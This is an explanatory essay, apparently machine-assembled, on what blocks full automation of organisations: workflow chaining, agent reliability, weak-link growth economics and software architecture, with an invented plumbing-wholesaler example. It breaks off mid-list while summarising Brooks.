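# Bottlenecks to full workplace automation: software architecture, business practices and robotics

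## What automating a whole organisation requires

Workplace automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. For most of its history, machines have taken over single tasks, as the power loom did with weaving and the calculator with adding, while people did everything around them. An organisation is fully automated when its regular output needs no human in any step, though people may still own the organisation and set its aims. No large firm works this way. AI has improved so rapidly since the early 2020s that it is now a serious question whether some soon will, and what stands in the way besides the AI itself. Three obstacles come up repeatedly: the software needed to join the separate tasks, the particular and often unwritten ways in which each firm does its work, and the machines needed to handle physical things. Informed people disagree about whether these will delay full automation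 by a few years or by decades.

### Task, workflow, job, organisation

A claim that AI "can do" some kind of work may refer to a task, a workflow, a job or a whole organisation. A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a customer's email and typing up the order it contains. A workflow is an ordered set of steps that turns a request into a finished result, such as all the steps from that email to the delivered goods and the paid invoice. A job is what one employee is paid to do, which usually includes parts of several workflows and a lot of work that belongs to none. An organisation has all its workflows and jobs, plus some way of deciding which ones to have, noticing when one has broken down, and changing it.

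The usual terms do little to distinguish these. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) defines process automation as assigning at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks, to a machine. By that definition, a firm has automated its order process once a program forwards each email to the right desk, even if people still do all the other work.

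An example from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can automate tasks without automating the whole workflow. A data scientist defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose AI does the middle three steps in sequence and the data scientist checks only the report. Finding the data and building the analysis count as automated because nobody checks them individually. Drafting the report counts as augmented because a person still verifies the result. AI now does three of the five steps, but the workflow still needs the data scientist to start and finish it.

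The order of the steps also affects what a firm automates. Checking a report takes the same effort whether AI did only the drafting or the analysis as well, so a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better because AI already does the neighbouring steps. When Demirer and colleagues compared sequences of work with records of actual AI use, the steps that AI carried out were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. A language model generated some of those sequences, but the result also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to what a firm can automate, and *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), which examines such counts, accepts this criticism.

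Jobs are even harder to reason about, because they can change without disappearing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on economic research that treats a job as a bundle of tasks. AI can remove one task from a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, while a bundle whose tasks depend strongly on each other may stay intact. Senior engineering seems to be a strong bundle. In Second Thoughts' *I'm a Senior Software Engineer*, an engineer who helped to build what became Google Docs recalls choosing among 14 storage systems. This took weeks of reading design documents and talking to people whose information was often out of date or biased towards the system they had built. Later, the same engineer's team spent months finding out why a search feature needed about six times the planned computing power. The cause was a few hundred heavily shared files among hundreds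 of millions. The essay's verdict on AI is out of date because it concerns GPT-4, but its account of the job still applies, and very little of the work it describes would appear on a list of programming tasks.

Automating a whole organisation involves authority as well as tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that a firm's tasks are not isolated, since decision rights sit at several levels and automation at one level affects the managers above it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how AI companies delegate their own research to agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools or a computer. They define the handoff as complete only when agents do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no human direction or authorisation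 left. This strict test would also apply to organisations outside AI research, such as a bakery or a bank.

### What agents can do in December 2026

Chatbots in 2023 answered a question and stopped, whereas an agent in late 2026 is given a goal and can work on it for hours, opening files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes, often alongside other agents. AI companies use agents most heavily. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and that the company's model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code added to its codebase. Claude also "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still set the broad direction and make the important decisions. At OpenAI, each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar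 day, eleven times the figure for May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, also finds rapid improvement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Success is uneven, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but in 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that looks finished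 can also contain mistakes that take a person considerable time to correct. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that requiring success four times in five reduces the manageable task to about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google. An order desk that got one order in five wrong would soon lose its customers, so even that success rate is too low for many firms.

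### The conditional question

Suppose that at some unspecified date these gaps close and AI systems learn to do most single tasks about as well as a competent employee. What work would remain before an organisation could run without human labour?

These bottlenecks might cause hardly any delay, because designing software, interviewing staff about how they work and engineering a robot hand all consist of tasks, and we are assuming that AI can do most tasks. Someone who expects a long delay could accept this but argue that some steps still involve waiting. A firm has to give the AI access to its systems, it can test a new order system only as fast as real orders arrive, and factories have to build the robots. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how much of the remaining work is thinking, which better AI speeds up directly.

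Software architecture means the decisions about a system's parts, data and connections that are hard to change later. An AI that reads an order perfectly still needs a way to enter it in the database the firm relies on, and two agents working at once must not sell the same item twice. Somebody has to design the interfaces (the agreed ways for programs to pass information or work to each other) and decide what happens when a step fails halfway. An existing firm usually does this while its old software is still taking orders.

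Business practices are a different difficulty, because an agent cannot follow a rule that nobody has told it. Firms do similar work in different ways, and much of the difference is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. In a book extract that StartupCafe.ro (2026) published, the head of an automation company argues that adopting AI requires "a description of how the work actually runs" as well as a model, and admits that such companies profit from this conclusion, though the argument does not depend on that interest. Exceptions, which the normal procedure does not cover, are a further difficulty. As *The Last Human Gate* (2026) observes, a firm cannot tell from a high success rate on routine cases whether the exceptions cost more than average, and it may find out only after it has reassigned the people who used to handle them.

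Robotics matters when the output is a physical object or when someone has to handle objects to produce it. Haldar's *The Automatic Corporation* imagines software that proposes products, tracks their sales and adjusts them. Haldar considers most of this within reach for a web application. Physical products lack the interfaces through which a program could act on them. A robot would have to provide those interfaces by grasping and moving objects in spaces designed for people. According to The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026), even humanoid robots with human-level abilities would leave practical problems, including the need for confidence that they are safe around people.

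Law, liability and customers' preference for dealing with people can also keep a person in a job that a machine could do. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* lists regulation and consumer mistrust separately from the difficulty of fitting AI into larger processes. In aviation, for example, much of the flying is the same whatever the aircraft carries, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* predicts that cargo and military aircraft will fly themselves well before passenger aircraft do, partly because regulation is lighter and nobody on board wants the reassurance of a pilot. The two kinds of limit overlap, since a safety rule for warehouse robots is a legal limit that also shapes the engineering, but legal and customer limits are largely a separate subject.

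### One order through an invented wholesaler

A hypothetical plumbing parts wholesaler employs 200 people and stocks 30,000 different items in one warehouse. Its order system is 20 years old. Some customers have bought from it for even longer, and their prices are based on phone conversations that nobody recorded in full. On a Monday morning, one of these customers, a heating contractor, leaves a voicemail asking for forty of the same valves as for the school job, the usual fittings to go with them, and delivery to the site on Thursday.

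| Step | What happens | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sales clerk listens to the voicemail and opens an order. | Software connection |
| 2 | The clerk looks up which valves went to the school and recalls what "the usual fittings" means for this contractor. | Software connection, unwritten rule |
| 3 | The clerk compares the contractor's unpaid bills with its credit limit. | Software connection |
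| 4 | The clerk replaces the list price with a discount that the sales director agreed by telephone years ago. | Unwritten rule |
| 5 | The order system shows 46 valves in stock. A warehouse worker goes to the shelf and counts 34. | Software connection, hand |
| 6 | The clerk decides against offering another make for the six missing valves: this contractor accepts substitutes for fittings, never for valves. | Unwritten rule |
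| 7 | A buyer orders six valves through the manufacturer's website, for Wednesday. | Software connection |
| 8 | A picker collects the goods from the shelves. | Hand |
| 9 | A packer checks them and keeps the chrome parts away from the loose brass, which scratches them. | Hand, unwritten rule |
| 10 | A dispatcher assigns the order to a van, and warehouse staff load it. | Software connection, hand |
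| 11 | The driver leaves the boxes with the foreman, because the site office has lost deliveries before. | Hand, unwritten rule |
| 12 | The clerk sends the invoice, and the accounts department matches the payment to it. | Software connection |

Of the twelve steps, seven need a software connection, five need knowledge of an unwritten rule, and five need physical work; five steps need two of these. Hardly any step is difficult in itself. Agents can already understand a voicemail and compare two balances, but an order system of this age may have no interface for other programs, in which case an agent would have to use the clerk's screen. Step 4 is trivial for anyone who knows about the discount, but an agent that does not will bill a long-standing customer at the list price and break a promise. At step 5 the record is wrong, and an agent cannot tell from the record alone that six valves are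 missing.

This is also only one workflow. The wholesaler takes returns, hires drivers, chases late payers and decides each year which items to drop, and some of the people in the table do several of these tasks in a day. According to Scientific American, improving one process does not necessarily make the organisation more effective.

### The automated corporation

One scenario of a corporation without human workers is written as a history looking back from 2041. Its author presents it as a possibility rather than a prediction. In the late 2020s, workers consult AI on everyday tasks, firms collect data on exactly what they want from each task, and managers rebuild workflows around whatever automates well. In the 2030s, specialised AI systems begin to advise on what to automate next. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management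 spreads over the following years, but many firms keep people for physical tasks until cheap general-purpose robots arrive late in the decade. By 2041, AI systems propose the basic case for most new companies and build their core systems. Human boards remain, largely because the law requires them, and even board members hand much of their work to AI.

Little in this history resembles an artificial employee. Most of the work follows standard routes that use a specialised agent only briefly. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that their owners can copy, merge and multiply at will. If firms must convert what they already have, the wholesaler's old order system and telephone discounts are obstacles. A new competitor made of copied AI workers would avoid both, but it would also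 lack the wholesaler's existing customers and would still need a way to fetch valves from a shelf.

One small shop gives some idea of how far AI is from running a whole organisation. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude, with a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by video call. It also handles the banking, pricing and staff rotas. After about five months the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that an AI-run vending machine had become profitable by late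 2025, whereas the shop and a café in Stockholm at first lost money on rent and wages.

Luna hired people because the shop needed them for physical work, but it also had trouble managing them. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) also reported that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's workers, prompted it to search its memory for existing rules. Staff at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

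## How a few unautomated steps limit the output of the whole

The plumbing wholesaler's order goes through twelve steps, and all twelve must go well for the contractor to have the right valves on Thursday. If AI is excellent at eleven of them, the twelfth could add a minor expense or cancel most of the benefit. Economists and engineers have several formulas for estimating this effect, which give different answers because a bad step can spoil the product, delay it or limit how much the firm can make.

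### Errors along a chain

Suppose an AI gets each of an order's twelve steps right 98% of the time, and an error at one step does not make errors at other steps more likely. The chance that the whole order goes right is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78%, so more than one order in five goes wrong. For 99% of orders to be right, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

This is too pessimistic where mistakes are easy to notice. If a check catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate at each step falls to 0.2%, and about 98% of orders come out right. But the checker needs a way to find the right answer, and nothing in the wholesaler's order system shows that an invoice at the list price is wrong.

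In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. According to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he was partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. In Kremer's O-ring model, each task has a quality between zero and one, and the product's value is that of a perfect product multiplied by all these qualities. Improving a task is therefore worth more when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 9% of a perfect product's value if the other tasks have a combined quality of 0.9, but only 3% if their combined quality is 0.3.

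*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In an invented example, a worker divides the day equally between three tasks, a perfect day's output is worth $1,000, and the quality of each task is the square root of its share of the day. Each task has a quality of 0.58, and the output is worth $192. If a machine with a quality of 0.8 takes over one task, the other two improve to 0.71 and the output is worth $400. A second such machine lets the worker spend the whole day on the last task, which raises the output to $640. Even a single machine with a quality of 0.5, below the worker's original 0.58, would raise the output from $192 to $250.

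In this example the first machine adds $208 and the second adds $240. If each costs $220 a day, a firm that buys one loses money and a firm that buys both makes a small profit. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve gradually. A firm that has rejected AI for one task after another may therefore still be close to adopting it for all of them.

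They also find that partial automation can raise pay, because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans was only part of the job. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more.

### The speed-up formula

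If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine hours of a ten-hour job 100 times faster, those hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the tenth hour remains. The job still takes 65 minutes, so it is only about 9 times faster overall. Making the nine hours 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than five more minutes, whereas doubling the speed of the remaining hour would save 30. That hour is now 92% of the job, so the firm has a strong reason to speed it up.

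The formula also applies to labour. Staff who spend one hour on each order instead of ten can handle ten times as many orders, if they can all do the remaining work and customers want ten times as many valves. One firm might take the extra customers from its competitors, but a whole economy can't do that, and it can use only so much of any one product.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential step that limits total output however much the other steps improve. Aghion, Jones and Jones connect this idea with the economist William Baumol's "cost disease" and suggest that growth may be held back by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

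How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If it were high, the wholesaler could compensate for a shortage of drivers by sending out more invoices. With two groups of tasks, the usual production function is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of work that the two groups produce, and α₁ and α₂ are their weights. At an elasticity of one half, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

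1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂

If the first group accounts for a share s of total costs, then α₁/Y₁ is the same share of the right-hand side. If AI then produces unlimited amounts of the first group's work, that term falls to zero, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and total output rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − s). If s is 90%, output rises tenfold. This is also the ceiling in the speed-up formula, because the two formulas are mathematically the same at this elasticity. For any elasticity σ below one, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), and small differences in σ have large effects.

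| Share of costs with unlimited output | Rise in total output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

At an elasticity of one or more there is no ceiling at all.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply this idea to AI. The newest version appeared in November 2026. The numbers are preliminary and have changed between drafts, and the March draft includes a warning about this on its first page. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by at most about 2% at an elasticity of one half. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and at their preferred elasticity of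 0.3, an unlimited amount of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

That last figure is too low as a prediction because the calculation holds everything else fixed, which leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a rise of about 48%, which is two and a half times as much but still surprisingly small for free and unlimited thinking.

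The evidence for a low elasticity in the past is fairly good. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. They also note that the share of income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown. The elasticity is probably lower within a single workflow than in the whole economy, because an order that is perfect except for the delivery is worth nothing to the contractor.

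### From past automation to a forecast

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches to the machine, the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. Productivity rises later because the machine improves faster than the person would have.

To measure this, they make the key assumption that firms, on average, first automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as solving complex equations, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and grasping are easy for people and hard for machines. To count the automated tasks, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By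 these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti find that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They then imagine that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but that machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated as they really did. The United States would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) between 1950 and 2023. Improving the machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping because the other tasks limit total output.

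If the elasticity is 0.1, the 87% falls to 57%, which is still most of the growth. ChatGPT's task estimates are a bigger worry. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, which nearly eliminates the result. So the headline figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of, for example, how much of a car factory's work was automated in 1957.

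For the future, they add a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines lead to more automation. They simulate two versions:

- AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, income is higher than it would be under constant growth by only 13% in the March draft and 15% in Jones's slides from May.
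- Machines in the whole economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 in the March draft, and the slides have 7.3% and 13%. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, which in practice means that the model no longer describes a real economy.

The infinite income depends on AI and robots eventually doing every essential task. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow simulation, though, the results look the same for 75 years whether the last few tasks are automated late or never.

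In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of a journal article, Jones (2026) allows for growth above 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. He discloses there that he has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026 and that he finished the article before the company approached him. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

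### Two critics

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in this model a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas real inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding up production because fixing it is most profitable. The speed-up formula supports this, because the last slow hour soon accounts for almost all the time a job takes. However, firms have always had this incentive, and from 1950 to 2023 they automated roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. For Coey's objection to change the forecast much, AI has to make the tasks that hold up production easier to automate, as well as more profitable to automate. That may well be happening, but this claim about AI's abilities needs its own evidence.

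Coey also wants to add digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti can already count a digital worker as a machine. Digital workers also relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the task that causes it, so adding excellent digital order clerks doesn't help when the bottleneck is moving valves from the shelf to the van.

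Coey's point about people and machines working on the same task is stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can replace a person at a task but never help that person do it better. If AI helped electricians and nurses improve by 2% a year at the work only they can do, long-run growth with permanent weak links would be about 2% instead of 0.5%. The historical data are inconclusive because the estimate depends on the automation rate. With ChatGPT's automation rate, people's own improvement and all other sources of growth together come to at most −0.1% a year, but with half that rate they could be as high as 1.1%. Coey also argues that a model with only one kind of idea cannot represent AI that improves AI. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation is at best a rough substitute, since it speeds up all machines from the start.

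The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the faster simulation. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about dates, mostly for robots, rather than about the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will probably still do some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will surpass people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

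With these dates, the model would produce explosive growth, as it does whenever machines take over every task. Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is only partly right, because energy or land can be a weak link too. If one such input accounted for 10% of costs and could not grow at all, while everything else became unlimited, output at an elasticity of 0.3 would rise only 2.7 times, which is less than four years of growth at 30%. Energy supply can grow, and Bayesian Investor expects limits of this kind after 2030. The forecast therefore needs fast construction of power stations as well as fast robots. Its main evidence is that AI can complete ever longer software tasks, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the trend extends to physical work.

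### Checking and chains of AI steps

The growth models treat tasks as separate items and ignore their order, which matters a great deal in a workflow, as the data scientist example from Demirer and colleagues showed earlier. Their model has three kinds of step: manual steps, which a person does without AI; augmented steps, which AI does and a person checks; and automated steps, which AI does and nobody checks individually. An AI step on its own always needs a check, so automation is possible only within a chain of neighbouring AI steps, where a person checks the result of the last one.

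Checking thus takes the same time however long the chain is, but each added step makes an error more likely. Suppose a workflow has six steps, each of which takes a person ten minutes. A check also takes ten minutes, and if the result fails, the AI repeats the chain and the person checks it again. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability q, a chain of n steps needs 10/qⁿ minutes of checking on average. If we ignore the AI's own time, the arrangement that takes the least time depends on q as follows.

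| AI's success rate at each step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 69% or less | A person does all six steps | 60 minutes |
| 70% | AI does all six, with checks after the third and sixth | 58 minutes |
| 79% | AI does all six, with checks after the third and sixth | 41 minutes |
| 80% | AI does all six, with one check at the end | 38 minutes |
| 90% | AI does all six, with one check at the end | 19 minutes |

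While the AI improves from 50% to 69%, the firm has no reason to use it. At 70% the firm switches from using AI for none of the six steps to using it for all of them, a change that its earlier use of AI would not have predicted. Demirer and colleagues show that such sudden reorganisations at a quality threshold are a general feature of their model. They offer this as one explanation of the "productivity J-curve", in which the benefits of a new technology arrive late.

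The position of the steps matters as well as their number. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time but can do only three of the six steps. If the three are next to each other, one check covers them all and the job takes 44 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, each needs its own check. Using the AI for a step then takes longer on average than doing it by hand, so the job still takes an hour. Demirer and colleagues call this scattering of steps "fragmentation". It explains why a short physical step can add more time to a job than the step itself takes. When a warehouse worker must count the valves on the shelf in the middle of an order, the count may take only a minute, but it splits the office work into two chains, each with its own check.

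Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions by combining the work sequences and records of AI use mentioned earlier with human ratings of which tasks AI can do.

1. AI-executed steps should be next to each other, and they are.
2. AI should be more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues compared similar steps in different workflows and found this pattern.
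3. When two workflows have the same share of steps that AI could do, AI should actually do fewer of them in the more fragmented workflow. This was also true.

The second test is the most convincing because it compares similar steps across workflows. Neighbouring steps often resemble each other, and that alone could produce the clusters in the first test. The second test removes much of this problem, but it does not rule out that people in some lines of work are keener on AI and use it for everything.

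In the model, every chain ends with a person who checks the result, so even a perfectly efficient firm employs people. For full automation, this limitation matters more than any of the tests. A firm without people would need AI reliable enough to go unchecked, or a second AI whose checks the owners trust.

### Tangled tasks and the last one percent

In Overcoming Bias' *A Tangled Task Future*, the economist Robin Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, where people start with the loosest cable in the loosest part of the pile. He calls a task "tangled" when it requires detailed coordination with many other tasks or with complicated facts about the world. Managing, selling, resolving conflicts and judging quality are tangled, and firms automate them late because changing one means adapting everything connected to it. Hanson adds that the human brain combines its many abilities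 better than most software does, and that this matters most for tangled work.

Hanson also compares people to a legacy system, meaning old software that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. Such software survives because so many other systems have adapted to it that nobody has enough reason to redesign everything. Offices, tools, contracts and languages have adapted to people in the same way. The comparison fits the wholesaler's telephone discounts well but the warehouse less well, because Hanson lists handling and moving objects among the less tangled tasks, and these have proved hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with coordination.

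Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that tangled connections between tasks can favour automation as well as hinder it. They make it expensive to give one task to AI while people do the neighbouring tasks, but also expensive to keep a person on that task once AI does most of the others. Tangled work may therefore stay with people for a long time and then move to AI in large blocks.

Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI capable of automating all of science and technology would transform the world. *Weak point in “most important century”* identifies the word "all" as the weakest part of that argument. AI might automate 99% of the work but, for instance, be unable to run the experiments it proposes or to get regulatory clearance for those it could run. Automating almost everything could then have a much smaller effect than automating everything. Under the weak-link formula, for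 example, if AI could do unlimited amounts of 99% of the work, measured by cost, total output would be multiplied by 100 at an elasticity of substitution of one half, but by only about 7 at 0.3. If AI could do unlimited amounts of all the work, total output would have no limit.

Karnofsky accepts the objection but replies that the fully automated part of the economy could be small. It might be enough for AI to make ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply the energy, materials and computing power to build more of themselves. Similarly, a company's founder can choose a business in which few steps need people, whereas the wholesaler has to complete all twelve steps. But nearly everything on Karnofsky's list is a physical product, so the reply works only if robots can do the mining and manufacturing. Karnofsky also concedes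 that he has not shown how this could happen without waiting for people or for real experiments.

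## What software architecture work consists of and why it takes time

Seven of the twelve steps in the wholesaler's order need a software connection, and a programmer or an AI could probably write the code for most of them quickly. The architecture takes longer because it consists of the decisions that are hard to change later. For example, changing how the firm identifies a customer means altering every program that refers to customers.

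### Five kinds of decision

An architect first divides the system into parts, called modules. The wholesaler might have one each for orders, stock, prices and invoices. For every fact the modules use, the firm must choose a system of record, the database to trust when two disagree. A contractor's address may now be stored in the order system, the drivers' route planner and the accounts department's files. If the contractor moves, somebody has to update all three, and until then the goods and the bill may go to different places.

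The parts then need interfaces, and every word and number has to mean the same thing on both sides. If the order program sends a "2" for a fitting that the warehouse stocks in boxes of ten, the contractor could get two fittings or twenty.

Planning for failures takes more thought. Suppose a program orders six valves from the manufacturer and the connection drops before an answer arrives. The manufacturer may or may not have received the order, so the wholesaler may end up with twelve valves if the program resends it and none if it doesn't. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the manufacturer's computer can recognise a repeat, but the manufacturer has to agree to this beforehand.

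An architect also has to plan how to change the system while people are using it. If the wholesaler opens a second warehouse, each item needs two stock figures instead of one, and the firm can't close for a week while programmers alter everything. A safer way is to add the new figures next to the old one, update both for a while, switch the programs to the new figures one at a time, and delete the old figure once no program reads it. The code for this is short, and most of the time is spent waiting between stages to see whether anything breaks.

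### Where to divide a system

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that dividing a system by the steps of the work, though the obvious approach, is almost always a mistake. His example was a small program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

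Parnas compared two designs of the same program. The first had a module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) and another to run them in order. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the rest. For example, only one module contained the method of storing the lines, and the others had to call it to read a letter. If the text outgrows the computer's memory and the storage method has to change, every module has to be changed in the first design, but only one in the second.

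The wholesaler's table of twelve steps is the kind of flowchart Parnas warned against using to divide up a system. If the firm gives each step its own agent or script, and all of them read the stock table directly, adding the second warehouse will break every one. Parnas's principle is to start from the decisions that are likely to change, such as how the firm counts stock or agrees prices, and confine each to one part of the system. To do this, the designer needs some idea of how the business will change, and the existing code contains little about that.

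Parnas also pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs. They differ only when someone has to understand or change them, so testing how the finished program runs is not enough to tell a good architecture from a bad one. The evidence is modest, though, because a good programmer could have written the index program in a week or two, and Parnas called the claim that the second design is easier to understand a subjective judgment.

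### Connections between systems and between people

Connecting n systems directly to one another can take up to n(n − 1)/2 connections. If all the systems instead exchange messages in one format through a shared interface, each needs only one connection.

| Systems | Possible direct connections | Connections to a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

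A firm that goes from 20 systems to 100 has five times as many systems and 26 times as many possible connections between them. No firm builds all of these connections. If each of the 100 systems exchanged data with only four others, there would be 200 connections, and the total would grow no faster than the number of systems. But somebody still has to work out which pairs matter, and systems can affect each other without a direct connection. For instance, a discount for orders placed by Monday may bring in more orders than Tuesday's delivery vans can carry.

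The shared interface creates its own problems. All 100 systems need one definition of a customer, even if the sales staff mean the firm that pays and the drivers mean the building site. Every system also depends on the central component. If it works 99.9% of the time, the whole firm still stops for almost nine hours a year. A change to the common format can affect every system at once.

Conway (1968) observed in *How Do Committees Invent?* that the number of possible communication paths between designers is similarly about half the square of the number of people, so ten designers have 45 and fifty have 1,225. Organisations therefore restrict who talks to whom, and Conway argued that this shapes what they build. Two programs can exchange data only if the groups that designed them have agreed on an interface, so the connections in the software copy those between the groups. In one of his examples,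 an organisation assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and three to another. The first ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The compiler example is only an anecdote, and Conway concedes in a footnote that the argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. Still, the argument plausibly explains why firms end up with separate sales and warehouse systems that show different stock levels.

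AI may weaken this effect. A single AI system could design all the wholesaler's software without having to coordinate separate teams, and copies of one agent have no departmental interests to protect. However, the wholesaler's existing systems already mirror its departments' structure, and the manufacturer, the bank and the delivery firms will continue to design their own. Conway also argued that two people working for a year would design a different, and probably better, system than a hundred people working for a week. Large teams of agents may have the same problem, although they can share a written design much faster than a hundred people can discuss it.

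### Deciding what to build

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software development into accidental ones, which come from tools such as slow computers and awkward programming languages, and essential ones, which come from specifying, designing and testing a structure of interlocking ideas. Most of the big improvements of earlier decades came from removing accidental difficulties, and Brooks argued that such improvements could not continue forever. By the speed-up formula, removing all accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up more than nine-tenths of their effort.

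Brooks gave four reasons why the essential work stays hard:

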